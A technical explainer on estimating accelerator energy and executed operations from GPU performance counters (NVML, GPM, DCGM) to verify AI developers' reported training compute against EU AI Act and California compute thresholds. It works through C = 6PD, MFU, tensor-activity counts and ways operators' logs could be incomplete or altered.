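# Estimating accelerator energy from performance counters to check training-compute claims

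## Compute thresholds, accelerator power and the missing meter

Counter-based energy estimation is a way to estimate how much electricity a computer chip used without measuring it. Modern chips contain performance counters, small registers that count events such as instructions executed or cycles in which a unit was busy. Engineers fit a formula to these counts on a chip whose power they can measure, then apply it where they can't measure power. The technique comes from computer engineering, where people use it to manage heat and battery life, and its possible use in AI governance is newer. Several laws attach duties to AI models based on how much arithmetic was used to train them. Arithmetic takes energy, so an energy estimate might help an outsider check the figure a developer reports.

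Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the total above which legal duties begin. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating by compute threshold. Large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, and governments can restrict access to the chips. Operations can also be counted, though this helps only someone who has access to the count.

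### The thresholds and who supplies the figure

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the new text. The European Commission's new enforcement powers matter more to a verifier. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

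The EU rules also set lower thresholds based on compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative level at which a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. US Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for federal reporting from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

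In every case, the developer that would carry the extra duties also supplies the compute figure. An EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will cross it, and must keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. Ansari found no independent technical mechanism for checking a reported total in the EU, the US or the UK.

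### Two ways to compute training compute

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The architecture-based method starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and it leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. For a model 10,000 units wide trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the omitted part adds roughly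 14%.

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak the chips achieve.

For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer used 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, for 33 days at 40% of peak, the second formula also gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold.

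The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. For this run, the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer could therefore report any figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 in good faith, satisfy the accuracy rule, and still have trained a model above the threshold. Providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties, which a verifier can use as a starting point. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models.

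U is the soft number in the hardware formula. The annex describes it only as average GPU utilisation, and in its own examples the Commission simply assumes 50%. Two quite different quantities go by similar names. The one that fits the formula is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define it as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations the model needs per token) / peak operations per second

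In the example, the 8,000 chips together process about 5.3 million tokens per second and each token needs 6 × 10^11 operations, which gives the 40% used above. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, however inefficiently. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 short training jobs on six kinds of GPU. When each step processed a single sequence, MFU was about 1% while the Nvidia cards displayed 40–55% utilisation. With 128 sequences per step, MFU reached 28–44% and displayed utilisation had already levelled off near 90%. An AMD card showed 100% throughout. Anyone who used 90% instead of 40% in the example would get 2 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the developer had exceeded the threshold.

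H must also be chosen carefully, because a chip's peak rate depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peaks of Nvidia's A100 as 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a chip-hour can count for 32 times as many operations in 8-bit integers as in 32-bit arithmetic.

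### Operations the model requires and operations the chip executes

When U is MFU, both formulas count only the operations a model requires. Chips often execute more, and the standard example is activation recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8.

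In the example, full recomputation raises the executed total to 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission does not require providers to count recomputation, so the reportable figure stays at 9 × 10^24, below the threshold. MFU also stays at 40%, although the chips are now working at 53% of their peak. Kimpson and colleagues count hardware operations because every operation the chips perform uses energy, including recomputation. A verifier who estimates compute from energy and forgets to subtract recomputation would wrongly conclude that an honest developer had exceeded the threshold.

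Recomputation is only one item on a longer list. The legal definition covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Commission's examples draw the boundary in places no electrical instrument could find:

| Work done on the accelerators | Counts toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Passes that update the model, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, discarded samples included | Yes |
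| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | No |
| Training a reward model, or a parent model for distillation | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |

The activities in all eight rows use electricity, and some of the work that counts toward the declared total may have happened months earlier or on another cluster. Anyone comparing that total with an energy estimate for one cluster over one period therefore needs a record of which jobs ran there during that period.

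### What the AI Act accepts when nobody measured the energy

Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document the computational resources used in training, the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the energy consumption is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computational resources used.

This concession is sensible for ordinary environmental reporting, but it makes a check on compute circular. If a provider estimates energy by multiplying 9 × 10^24 operations by a typical energy per operation, a verifier who divides by the same value gets 9 × 10^24 back. If the provider had understated its compute by half, the energy figure would also be half as large, and the two would still agree. A verifier therefore first needs to establish whether a documented energy figure was measured by an instrument.

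Some providers may have no energy figure to report. The documentation form for the EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes training energy, but the Green Software Foundation, an industry body focused on software emissions, points to an exemption for providers who lack critical information from their compute or hardware supplier. Providers send the completed form to the AI Office only on request.

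The EU AI Act's documentation rules could become stricter. Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement and calculation methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable". Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a 2026 consultation on how to measure energy across a model's life, including training. The Act already treats energy as evidence about compute in one place. When the Commission decides on its own initiative whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, Annex XIII lets it estimate training compute from other variables, including estimated energy consumption. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) surveyed eleven jurisdictions and found few AI-specific energy-disclosure rules outside the EU.

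### Where a chip's power goes

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and energy is power added up over time. If each of the 8,000 chips in the example drew its rated maximum of 700 watts for 33 days, they would use about 4,400 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, networking and the host computers.

A standard approximation splits the power of a chip into two parts:

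P = αCV²f + P_static

The first part is switching power. A chip represents ones and zeros by the presence or absence of charge on its wires and transistor gates, and charging them takes energy.

- C is the capacitance of the chip's logic: how much charge all those wires and gates hold for each volt applied. The design of the chip fixes it.
- V is the supply voltage. It enters squared, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 volts adds 27% to switching power at the same clock speed.
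- f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second.
- α is the activity factor, the fraction of the capacitance that actually switches in a given cycle. An idle arithmetic unit contributes little to it.

P_static is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes. Most of it comes from current leaking through transistors that are not switching, and this leakage grows as the chip warms.

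Performance counters can help estimate two terms in the equation, α and f. Counts of instructions and busy cycles help estimate α, because a busier chip switches more of its circuitry, and a cycle count divided by elapsed time gives f. Voltage and temperature have to come from other sources. The counts don't fully determine α, because it also depends on the values the chip is multiplying, as Kimpson and colleagues point out. Two runs with identical instruction counts can draw different power if one multiplies mostly zeros.

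### Counters, sensors and meters

People who write about monitoring often treat three instruments as one. For instance, Ansari relays a list of the H100's "performance counters" that includes floating-point operations, memory accesses and power consumption. The first two are event counts, but power consumption is a sensor reading.

A performance counter registers events and contains no electrical measurement. Turning its contents into watts takes a model, and the model can be wrong.

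An on-board power sensor is a circuit on the accelerator board that measures power directly. Nvidia's and AMD's management software reports its readings at least several times a second. Many Nvidia cards also keep a running total in joules, which programmers call an energy counter although it comes from the sensor. Researchers commonly treat these readings as the true values. Enskat and Wiesner did so throughout their study, and compared the readings with wall-power measurements for two of their six devices.

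An external meter sits on the power supply, outside the machine. Its reading reaches the verifier without passing through any chip or software the operator controls, whereas counters and on-board sensors rely on the operator's equipment to report accurately. However, Enskat and Wiesner note that external meters need dedicated instrumentation and do not scale easily to large clusters. Most data centres meter their total supply, but that figure combines the power used by every job in the building with the power used for cooling.

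### When the verifier has no meter

Meter readings are probably missing most often because the training run ended before a meter was installed. The EU rules make this routine, because providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and some of those models finished training long before anyone asked about their energy use. Estimates for those runs have to rely on whatever the operator's systems logged.

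A developer that rents a cloud company's machines for training usually has no access to the power feed, and the building's meter combines the developer's consumption with that of every other tenant. The cloud company's billing records, which Ansari rates as usable now, show chip types, chip-hours, network layout and sometimes power draw. However, they cover only one provider's business and exclude machines the developer owns.

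Verifiers sometimes cannot get access to a data centre to install a meter. Two states that distrust each other may never agree to allow foreign instruments in their data centres. Even in the EU, the enforcement powers listed in the Commission's guidelines include requests for information, model evaluations, demands for corrective measures and fines, but not fitting a meter to a power line.

Some devices have no sensor that measures the GPU's power separately. On Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded board popular for experiments, one sensor channel covers the GPU and the main processor together. In a rented virtual machine, the cloud company decides which readings the customer can see, and the customer may get some event counts but no power figure, or neither.

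## Deciding whether an energy estimate is the right check

A verifier who has event counts but no power figure can estimate training compute in three ways. The first multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak rate, which gives an upper bound. The second, a direct count, calculates the number of operations from counters that record how busy the arithmetic units were. The third estimates energy from the counters and divides it by the energy per operation. If the counters are the only evidence, the third method is the worst, though there are still good reasons to estimate the energy.

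### A ceiling from chip-hours

The 8,000 H100s in the example ran for 33 days, or 6.3 million chip-hours. If they had run at their 16-bit peak throughout, they would have executed 2.3 × 10^25 operations. That upper bound is more than twice the EU threshold, so it can't be used to show that the developer stayed below the threshold.

Counting chip-hours works better for smaller developers. Reaching 10^25 operations takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 million in 8-bit, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high. A developer that used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have crossed the threshold, whatever software it ran. The calculation needs complete billing records but no telemetry from inside the chips.

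The ceiling is loose because real training achieves far less than the hardware's peak throughput. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks across a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters. At 20% MFU, the ceiling is five times the true figure.

### Counting operations directly

Tightening the ceiling requires a utilisation figure. The developer's own MFU doesn't help, because using it in the hardware formula cancels the peak rate and leaves tokens times operations per token, which is the architecture formula again. A counter of arithmetic activity gives a utilisation figure that doesn't depend on the declared model size or token count.

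Nearly all the arithmetic in training happens in tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers. An H100 has 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and the tensor cores in each can do 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle. Nvidia's monitoring software reports "tensor activity", which Nvidia's *Profiling* documentation defines as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipeline was active. So:

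operations = tensor activity × clock frequency × operations per cycle × time

Suppose one H100 in the example logged an average tensor activity of 55% at an average clock of 1,400 MHz. The chip can do 132 × 4,096 = 540,672 operations per cycle, so it averaged

0.55 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 540,672 ≈ 4.16 × 10^14 operations per second

or 42% of its peak. Over 33 days that comes to 1.19 × 10^21 operations, and 8,000 such chips would have executed 9.5 × 10^24. The developer declared 9 × 10^24.

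A utilisation estimate based on tensor activity also needs the clock speed. In a load test Nvidia published for the A100, tensor activity was about 93%, but the chip delivered about 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of its peak. A clock 13% below maximum would account for the gap. Each clock reading is a snapshot, whereas tensor activity is an average over the interval. Pedersen and colleagues saw an H100's clock swing between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during a single sustained multiplication. The swings average out, though. On a newer GB200, reading the clock every 30 seconds instead of every second changed the utilisation estimate by less than a quarter of a percentage point over 50 minutes.

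Number format is a much bigger problem. An H100 does twice as many operations per cycle in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit, but tensor activity looks the same in both. The log in the example is consistent with 9.5 × 10^24 operations if the run used 16-bit arithmetic throughout, 1.5 × 10^25 if 60% of the active cycles were 8-bit, and 1.9 × 10^25 if all of them were. Pedersen and colleagues present it as an advantage that the measure doesn't depend on format. That is true for someone managing a fleet, but a verifier needs to get the format from another source. Nvidia's developer profiler has separate counters for half-precision and integer tensor work, according to the forum thread *Get tensor core usage through nvml*, but the routine monitoring counter combines them.

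Padding makes the count too high. Tensor cores work through a matrix in tiles of fixed size, and the software fills any incomplete tile with zeros, which the chip multiplies like any other numbers. With tiles 256 wide, a matrix 4,100 wide needs 17 tiles and is padded to 4,352, which adds 6% more work. For square matrices at least 4,096 wide, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2–3% when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% when they were arbitrary, with a maximum near 12%. Taking 5% off the example's count brings it to 9.0 × 10^24.

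The direct count correctly handles sparsity in a mixture-of-experts model, where only some of the parameters process each token, because unused parameters cause no busy cycles. Recent Nvidia chips also have a sparse mode that skips multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. In this mode, each busy cycle represents twice as many nominal operations, and nothing in the definition of tensor activity shows when this happens. The verifier has to find out whether the operator used this mode and decide whether to count the skipped multiplications.

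The counter also includes the work of recomputing activations. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video model whose training software reported 26% MFU while the counters implied 34%. Adding recomputation to the software's formula raised its figure to 33%. They treat the 26% as the error, but it is the better starting point for the EU total, which can leave out recomputation.

Counting only tensor-core work misses little. Matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer. The H100's ordinary cores perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as its tensor cores, so a training run moved onto them to avoid being counted would be much slower.

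Pedersen and colleagues compared the count with the MFU that the training software reported for 608 real jobs on H100s. The two averages were almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but individual jobs differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The match was better for large jobs. In each size group from 768 GPUs upward, the average gap was between 2% and 12% of the reported MFU, well inside the Commission's 30% margin. For 16-GPU jobs, the average gap was about half the reported MFU.

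Software errors caused some of the worst disagreements between reported MFU and the counters. One mixture-of-experts job reported 54% MFU when the counters implied 26%, because the software had assumed that the experts worked on much wider vectors than they did. The corrected figure was 18%, so an honest developer had overstated its operations threefold, and comparison with the counters revealed the error. All of this evidence comes from Nvidia's engineers studying cooperative users, so we can learn little from it about falsified logs.

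More exact counts are possible for short stretches. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on embedded boards, profiled 20 batches of each workload and added up the operations as

2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions

The boards lacked some of the necessary counters, so the profiling took place on a workstation GPU. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that full profiling slows programs by a factor of 2 to 10, which rules it out for a 33-day run. A verifier could instead ask for a few profiled training steps and extrapolate to the full run. That would establish the format and padding for those steps, but the verifier would have to take the operator's word that the other steps were similar.

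### Why energy calculated from counters is not independent evidence

Suppose the verifier feeds the example's counters into a counter-based power model and gets an average of 550 watts per chip, or about 3,500 megawatt-hours for the run. The same counts always give the same energy estimate, so a verifier who already has the counts learns nothing more about the run from the estimate.

Information theory has a name for this, the data processing inequality. Write W for the work done, K for the counters and E = g(K) for the energy calculated from them. Then

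I(W; E) ≤ I(W; K)

where I(W; K), the mutual information, is how much knowing K reduces uncertainty about W. In practice E usually holds less, because very different work can need similar power. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WattsOnAI*, print a log from an Nvidia A800 in which one reading shows 4% tensor activity at 296 watts and the next shows 69% at 311 watts. Memory traffic was much heavier in the first. The power reading may lag behind the counters, which would exaggerate the resemblance, but memory traffic does use a lot of power.

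Suppose the operator halves the tensor activity in every log before handing the logs over. The direct count drops to 4.7 × 10^24. The energy estimate drops too, and so does any operation count derived from it. Both methods then indicate a smaller run, and the verifier may take their agreement as confirmation.

Agreement between two methods is useful evidence when their inputs differ. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists agreement between hardware-based and parameter-based estimates as a possible verification method. A direct count and the 6 · P · D formula have different inputs, since the count uses busy cycles and the formula uses the model's parameter count and the amount of training data.

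Calibrating the power model on a reference chip with a trusted meter adds outside knowledge about the chip, but not about what the operator ran. The calibration would be the same if the operator had trained a different model or left the machines idle. It can still expose a careless forgery. If the counters imply 900 watts on a chip with a 700-watt limit, either the logs or the power model must be wrong. But an operator could record a genuine smaller run and submit those counts. Every value would be physically plausible, and a perfect power model would give the energy of the smaller run instead of the one being checked.

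Unlike an estimate made from counters, measured power responds to things the counters don't record. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation for 16-bit multiplication, depending almost entirely on the values being multiplied. This spread also makes converting energy to operations imprecise, since two runs could use the same energy even if one performed twice as many operations. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on tamper-protected hardware that could count operations on the chip, lists power and performance counters as separate sources and suggests using one to cross-check the other, so that an attacker would have to falsify both. For that to work, the power reading has to come from an instrument rather than from the counters.

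So converting counters to energy and then to operations gains nothing. If the counters are accurate, calculating operations directly from them introduces less error, and if they are false, both results are wrong. The useful part of the energy method is the first step, estimating energy from the counters.

### Uses for the energy estimate

An energy estimate is most useful when compared with a separate energy record, such as a utility bill, a facility log or a declared figure in megawatt-hours. Suppose the facility log for the example shows 5,000 megawatt-hours against the estimated 3,500. Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that software energy estimates can miss cooling and peripheral equipment. The host computer can also account for part of the difference. In a short single-GPU test by Huang and colleagues, the GPU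 used only 57% of the combined energy of the GPU, main processor and memory. The test included idle time, so the GPUs' share in a busy training server should be higher.

If the verifier can establish that everything besides the accelerators adds 30%, the expected total is 4,550 megawatt-hours, which leaves 450 megawatt-hours unexplained. A 10% error in the power model would account for all of that. A larger surplus could mean unlogged jobs or machines, or another tenant on the same supply. If the record is below the estimate, the likely causes are a model that predicts too much power, a meter that covers fewer machines than the logs do, or inflated counters.

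If the estimate matches the declared energy, the logged activity is enough to explain the electricity, which leaves less room for unlogged work on that supply. A match doesn't show which number format the computation used, and it means nothing if the operator calculated the declared megawatt-hours from the same counters. Detailed power traces can reveal more than a total does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the repeating pattern of training steps in them.

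A counter-based estimate can also fill gaps when only some machines have meters. If 6,000 of the 8,000 chips have meters, the verifier can fit the power model on most of those, test it on the rest, and apply it to the 2,000 without. A cruder method is to estimate energy from the chips' rated power. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open models, uses rated power as an upper bound where nobody measured power, and puts typical draw at 60–80% of the rating. For 2,000 H100s over 33 days, this gives a range of about 670 to 890 megawatt-hours, or 14% either side of the middle. A counter-based model is only worth using if it is more accurate than that.

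A match on the test machines supports using the model on similar machines doing similar work. A mismatch means either the model is inaccurate on the test machines or some machines' counters are wrong. Neither result extends to the unmetered machines if the operator chose where the meters went. Placing the meters at random gives much stronger evidence about the unmetered machines. If the operator has doctored the counters on 5% of machines, 60 randomly placed meters have a 95% chance of landing on at least one of them, provided the operator can't steer work around the meters.

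The last use is energy disclosure, where Annex XI allows estimates. Demand for such figures may grow, since the Commission's 2026 consultation was also meant to support a possible AI energy label, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Estimates from counters are better for disclosure than estimates from rated power because counters reflect how hard the chips worked. If the estimate matches the declared compute, the provider has calculated the two figures consistently. A mismatch is more likely to come from a bookkeeping problem, such as an energy figure that includes failed runs the compute figure leaves out, than from a hidden run. Providers should state that the figure is an estimate from counters so that no one later treats it as a measurement.

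| Evidence the verifier has | Suitable route | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types and chip-hours | Ceiling | The most operations the listed chips could have executed |
| Tensor activity, clock and number format | Direct count | Executed operations, including padding and recomputation |
| Tensor activity and clock, format unknown | Direct count, repeated for each possible format | A range, at least a factor of two wide on an H100 |
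| Counters and a separately measured energy total | Counters to energy | Whether the logs can explain the electricity |
| Counters everywhere, meters on some machines | Counters to energy for the unmetered machines | A total energy figure for the cluster |
| Counters only, energy figure needed for disclosure | Counters to energy | An estimate with no value as a check on compute |

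## Obtaining the counters and judging whether to trust them

To make any counter-based energy estimate, the verifier first has to get telemetry, the readings that machines report about themselves, from the operator. A vague request can produce useless data. For example, an operator could answer a request for "utilisation logs" with years of displayed GPU utilisation, and the verifier would still not know how much arithmetic the chips did.

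### What to request

| Record | What to ask for | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Device inventory | Model, serial number, host machine and dates of service of every accelerator at the site | To check that the telemetry covers every chip |
| Job logs | Times, chips used, account, launch settings, number format and stated purpose of every job, including failed ones | To separate work that counts toward the declared total from work that doesn't |
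| Activity counters for each chip | Activity of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), tensor cores, ordinary arithmetic units and memory; data sent to the host (PCIe) and between chips (NVLink) | Inputs to the power model and the direct count |
| Clocks | Core and memory clocks, averaged over each interval with idle time included | To turn shares of cycles into numbers of cycles |
| Voltage | Core voltage, if the chip exposes it | Switching power rises with its square |
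| Temperature | Chip and memory temperatures | Leakage rises with heat |
| Power caps | The limit set on each chip, changes to it, and periods of throttling | To explain drops in clock speed |
| On-board sensor readings | Power and the running energy total, where they exist | To cross-check the estimate, within the sensor's accuracy |
| Versions and modes | Driver, firmware and monitoring software; confidential-computing and partitioning settings | These determine which counters work and what they cover |
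| Sampling | Interval, whether each value is an average or a snapshot, and how the database stores missing values | To avoid mistaking missing data for idle chips |

The inventory should include accelerators that the operator says the run did not use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that developers could report selectively if the verifier doesn't know which devices a cluster contained.

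One reading a minute is enough for a long run, provided the chip keeps counting between readings. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues collected data at that rate for four weeks from 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University (*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, 2026). They found the rate good enough for jobs that last two hours and are inactive for at most a fifth of that time. The example run lasted 47,520 minutes, so 8,000 chips would produce 380 million readings per metric, or about 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. The verifier can calculate the expected number of readings in advance, so missing rows are easy to spot.

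### How the chips produce the readings

Nvidia's basic monitoring interface is the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which supplies clocks, temperatures, power readings and throttling status. On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and later generations, it also supplies GPU Performance Metrics (GPM), which come from performance counters. According to Nvidia's *GPM Functions*, monitoring software takes two samples and the library calculates the metrics from them. The samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart. The counters run continuously, so the average for the interval includes any burst of activity between samples. Wassermann and colleagues note that software can't retrieve the raw counts.

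GPM partly solves the number-format problem. It has separate tensor figures for integer, half-precision and double-precision work, so a verifier could tell from an H100 log that a run did no 8-bit integer arithmetic. It has no separate figure for 8-bit floating point, the usual format for 8-bit training, so the verifier still needs the job's settings or some profiled steps to rule that format out.

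GPM metrics are easy to misread when the clock speed changes. SM utilisation is a share of clock cycles, and an idle chip usually runs fewer cycles per second than a busy one. In an example from Wassermann and colleagues, SM utilisation was 30%, and the chip's clock was about 1,850 MHz while programs were running but averaged 1,635 MHz with idle time included. The number of active cycles was therefore 30% of 1,635 million, or about 490 million per second. Using the busy clock would overstate it by 13%. The tensor metric seems to behave the same way.

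They also compared GPM's two SM metrics with Nvidia's detailed profiler on three applications. The raw values were off by 28 and 9 percentage points on average, partly because GPM includes idle time in its averages. Correcting for clock speed and idle time reduced the differences to about 2 points and 1 point.

Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is a service for monitoring whole clusters. It records counter-based metrics once a second by default and ten times a second at most. For chips older than Hopper, it is the most likely source of tensor-activity readings. It supplied them in Nvidia's load test of the A100, a pre-Hopper chip, although Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* that before Hopper, researchers could measure compute throughput only for one kernel (a single program launched on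 the GPU) at a time, with a profiler that slowed the work. Given the A100 readings, a verifier shouldn't assume that logs from an older run are worthless.

Nvidia's developer profilers give far more detail. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how they work. Every SM, cache slice and memory channel has its own counters, and the profiler assigns an event to each counter before the program runs. The chip then copies the totals into a buffer in the host computer's memory, where a closed-source Nvidia library turns them into metrics. For the H100, Wang and colleagues catalogued 2,785 raw counters and about 236,000 metrics.

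Ansari's list of H100 counters comes from researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, who suggested in 2024 that chip designers could adapt these counters for governance by adding logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. The task is harder than this suggests, because routine monitoring of a month-long run logs activity percentages and data rates instead of operation counts.

AMD's counterpart to NVML is the ROCm SMI library, which has a command-line tool called rocm-smi. AMD's ROCprofiler tools read detailed counters. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation for the Omnia cluster-management toolkit, gives a default interval of 10 seconds for both Nvidia and AMD cards. Metrics with similar names may still behave differently, as Enskat and Wiesner found with displayed utilisation.

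### Limits on what an operator can log

A chip can count only a few kinds of event at once. For instance, a program running on an Nvidia GPU can read eight counter registers, while the catalogue lists thousands of raw counters. When a request needs more than the hardware can count together, DCGM measures different groups in turn and estimates each metric from part of the time, which is called multiplexing. On Nvidia's T4, DCGM can measure tensor activity and SM activity together, but it has to alternate between tensor activity and half-precision activity.

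Multiplexing can leave false zeros in the logs. Nvidia warns that if the operator samples too fast, DCGM returns zeros while it works through the groups. Operators also pause DCGM when they need a developer profiler, which leaves blanks for every GPU DCGM monitors. If a database stores those blanks as zeros, the GPUs look idle and the energy estimate comes out too low.

Detailed profiling can slow a program severalfold, but an operator can profile very sparsely. McDougall and colleagues designed a system that profiles an occasional kernel, using only counters that don't require running the kernel again. The average slowdown was 0.045%. If the system profiles one kernel in N from a random starting point, the chance of catching a given kernel at least once in u runs is

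1 − (1 − 1/N)^u

With N = 100 and u = 1,000, that is above 99.99%. McDougall and colleagues had many users of the same application in mind. A training run repeats nearly the same kernels at every step, so the method could also sample number formats across a whole run if the operator sets it up beforehand.

Permissions also limit access to the counters. Nvidia's Linux drivers have required administrator rights for profiling counters since version 418.43, a restriction that Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* attributes to security. Administrators can open the counters to other users. A developer who rents machines may not have administrator rights, and the verifier would then have to ask the cloud company. The cloud company may also have split each chip into as many as seven instances with separate metrics. Schieffer and colleagues measured 16 usable SMs in the smallest instance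 of a 132-SM H100. Anyone who mistook that instance's activity for the whole chip's would overstate the work about eightfold.

Confidential computing, which encrypts data in use so that a machine's owner can't read a customer's model, can make the counters unavailable. According to Nvidia, the H100's full confidential mode, CC-On, disables all performance counters because attackers could use them to infer secrets. A separate mode, CC-DevTools, is for profiling. A developer who trained in CC-On to protect its model could therefore honestly report having no tensor-activity logs. Nvidia's statement covers the H100, so for later chips the verifier should check the documentation for the exact model and driver.

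Voltage is the reading a verifier is least likely to get. Neither GPM's metrics nor DCGM's profiling metrics include it. Schieffer and colleagues logged power, clock speed and throttling through NVML on an H100, but they don't list voltage among their readings. The verifier should still ask for it, but plan to use a power model that works without it.

### Why the readings depend on the operator

The operator holds the chips and administers the driver, monitoring software and database that the readings pass through. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset performance counters. This is convenient for debugging but unacceptable in a meter meant to check the user.

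Ansari compares three designs for metering operations on the chip. Adapted performance counters rate as the cheapest, because the silicon already exists, but also the weakest against a dishonest operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari proposes using existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and purpose-built hardware for treaties.

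That division is reasonable, since a company that falsified logs for 8,000 chips would risk fines and would probably need help from staff who might report it. But a developer whose true total is just above a threshold has a strong reason to mislead even under domestic law, so the verifier can't assume that a company will cooperate.

Some problems would show in the records themselves:

| Problem | Possible innocent cause | How it would show | When it would not show |
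|---|---|---|---|
| Missing devices | Repairs, replacements, moves between clusters | The inventory or job logs list chips that have no telemetry | The chips are missing from every record |
| Gaps | A crashed or paused monitoring service | Fewer rows than expected, or blanks | The database filled the gaps with zeros or averages |
| Altered or replaced records | Database migration, later averaging | Readings conflict with each other, with job times or with an earlier copy | The records are a genuine log of different work |
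| Mislabelled jobs | Default labels, reused launch scripts | Chip count, duration or settings don't fit the label | Two purposes require the same computation |

If the job logs assign 8,000 chips to the example run and telemetry covers only 7,600, the operator has to account for the other 400. This comparison catches chips that are missing from some records but present in others. To find a cluster that appears in none of the records, the verifier needs evidence from outside the operator's systems.

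The chip-hour ceiling, 2.3 × 10^25 operations in the example, limits how much work could go unrecorded during a gap. If 1% of the chip-hours have no telemetry, at most 2.3 × 10^23 operations could be missing, about 2.6% of the declared total, or twice that in 8-bit formats. The board's running energy total can narrow this range. If a chip's total rises by 3.3 kilowatt-hours over a six-hour gap, the chip averaged 550 watts, so it was working. The operator's equipment also supplies that total, so this check is better at resolving accidental gaps than at catching deception.

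Consistency tests for altered records can also flag genuine ones. Wassermann and colleagues never saw tensor utilisation exceed SM utilisation on the Aachen cluster, so a log that shows this is worth querying. SM utilisation did exceed GPU utilisation in their ordinary data, because the first is a share of cycles and the second a share of time, so that pattern alone does not suggest alteration.

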